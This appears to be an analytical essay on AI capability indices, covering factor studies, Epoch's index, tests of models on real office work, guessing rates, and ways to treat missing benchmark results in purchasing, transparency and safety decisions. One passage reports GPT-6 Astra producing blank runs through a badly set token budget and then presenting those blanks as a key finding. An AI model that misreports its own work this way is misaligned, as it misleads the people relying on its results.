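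The ADeLe Team, which developed the method of rating questions on 18 scales, contrasts three results that differ in how many factors they found in language models. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling), while David Ilić found only one. In 2025, Epoch's Greg Burnham used a similar method and found two, as reported in *Benchmark scores = general capability + claudiness*.

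The ADeLe Team attributes the disagreement to changing sets of models and narrow sets of tests. A factor can only appear if models differ on it. If every model in a study writes fluent English, fluency will not appear as a factor, even though it is an ability, and neither will a skill that every model lacks. According to the team, Burnham's benchmarks mostly tested reasoning and math, so a single dominant factor would be unsurprising and would not be evidence about speech.

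The ADeLe Team also argue that believing models have only one to three underlying capabilities is inconsistent with believing their abilities are "jagged", meaning excellent at some things and oddly poor at others. That seems too strong. One factor can account for most of the variation across many models and still poorly predict how a particular model does on a particular test. The team also have a rival method to promote, but their explanation of why the studies differ is convincing without it.

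Ho and colleagues use a single number for each model for simplicity, and they admit that no single number can describe a model fully. Their prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If a Claude model's image score had been missing, the predicted score would therefore have been too high.

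Adding factors can make the results less consistent between runs. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* describes a version of the index that uses four factors instead of one and includes groups of people as test-takers. Four of its ten runs settled on a somewhat different answer from the rest.

Scores on the index also change over time. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By October 23, their scores were 169 and 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch refits the whole index when new data arrive, so a model's score can change without any new result for that model. This doesn't matter if the reader compares models within one edition. The size of the gap between two scores is harder to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*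 compares the index to IQ and argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size.

### Evidence from late 2026

For some skills, Epoch's general index would have given a good estimate of an untested capability. Epoch has a separate index for cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on the general index and 171 on the cybersecurity index, so their general scores would have predicted their cybersecurity scores to within two points.

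Lee reports that Astra scored two points higher than Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 in math, but scored three points lower in software engineering, at 164 to 167. A three-point difference on the index corresponds to about 16 percentage points near the midpoint of a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and about six near the midpoint of one like WeirdML.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used different tests and found the same weakness in the next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The model came first overall on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields including chip design, law and biology, but the paper still calls it bad at software engineering. Each field has about 19 tasks on average, so a result for one field would be weak evidence on its own.

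Epoch AI's own office work is a better test of the reply because it resembles what a buyer wants to predict. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its daily business, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines a score as the share of rubric items met, with the rubric based on the standards Epoch applies to employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

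The next round tested six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met Epoch's employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's work and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

The 17-point gap is fair evidence that two models tied on the index can still perform differently at work, but it is weak evidence of how large the difference is. The test is small. If the second round also had 11 tasks, the gap would exceed its margin of error only if the standard deviation of the difference between the models across tasks was below about 25 points. Having only one attempt per task adds more noise. Epoch's staff also wrote and graded the tasks, which covered research and charts, a small part of office work.

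The ways a model fails are more informative than its average scores. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needs judgment. Clearly defined work is also the easiest to turn into a benchmark, so weak spots are probably more common among the capabilities missing from published results than among those included.

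How often a model guesses seems even harder to predict from its general capability. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge measures how often a model that doesn't get a question right gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In fall 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were only three points apart on Epoch's index in October.

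If two models each know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions, the one with a rate of 59% gives about 18 false answers to the other 30, and the one with a rate of 4% gives about one. The rates come from different effort settings, which may explain some of the spread but hardly all of it. It is fair to defend the index by saying that guessing is a habit rather than a capability, but that doesn't help a reader who wants to use a few scores to predict the rest of a model's behavior.

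Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, can also miss some capabilities. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs agree on limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

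*Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's AI-written summary of Kaplan's post, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. It also reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower, and therefore better, loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Someone who estimated these models' missing results from loss alone would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3. The index doesn't have this problem because its tests come after all the training, but it would be similarly misleading about any skill that its benchmarks don't cover.

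### Ways to treat a gap

An assessor who must judge a model with missing results can handle the gaps in several ways. The table applies five of them to the invented model above, whose true average is 68. Imputation means filling a gap with a prediction, which here is based on an assumed average of 65 for comparable models on the four missing capabilities.

| Treatment | Verdict on the invented model | What it assumes |
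|---|---|---|
| Ignore the gap | Strong on six capabilities, and nothing about the others | The missing capabilities don't matter for this decision |
| Average what exists | 80 overall | The model is as good at the missing capabilities as at the published ones |
| Count it as zero | 48 overall | The model can't do any of the missing tasks, or a missing result deserves no credit |
| Impute it | 74 overall | The model is typical, and nobody hid a result because it was bad |
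| Withhold judgment on that capability only | Six scores, four marked "unknown", and an overall average between 48 and 88 | Nothing about the missing scores |

How assessors treat missing results also affects a developer's incentive to hide bad ones. If they average only the reported results, the developer gains 12 points by hiding its four worst. If they impute the missing results, it gains six, because the estimates are based on the scores of better models. If they count missing results as zero, it loses 20.

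Buyers should usually withhold judgment on an untested capability. A law firm shouldn't reject a model because it hasn't been tested on reading sheet music. If the firm needs translation and that hasn't been tested, imputed scores can help it decide which models to try, but it should then try them on its own documents. Even a small trial helps a lot. If a model handles 40 of 50 documents well, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 67% to 89%.

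Similarly, Epoch gives a model no score for a field such as math unless it has results on at least two benchmarks in that field, though the model can still have a general score. Epoch also gives a cybersecurity score to a model that has enough hacking results but no general score, and labels it accordingly.

A transparency scorer should count a gap as zero, because the score measures what the developer disclosed. A company that tested speech and kept the result private has disclosed as little as one that never tested it, so the scorer doesn't need to know which happened. The invented developer should get 60% for coverage. The 48 in the table would be a bad number to publish, because it mixes disclosure with ability and would lead readers to think that the model can't translate.

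In a safety decision, the cautious assumption depends on whether the capability is harmful or protective. If nobody has tested whether a model can hack, the assessor should assume that it can and apply the matching safeguards until a test shows otherwise. Assuming that it can't would treat the model as harmless because nobody had checked. For an untested protective ability, such as recognizing a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, the cautious assumption is that the model lacks it.

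Imputation can justify extra caution in such a decision, since a model with a high general score probably has high hacking skill too. A low predicted score isn't enough reason to relax the safeguards, because the errors are often large and one wrong prediction could be very harmful. The company also can't just withhold judgment, because it has to decide whether to release the model. If it takes no precautions because the skill is unknown, it will release the model as though the model had passed the test.
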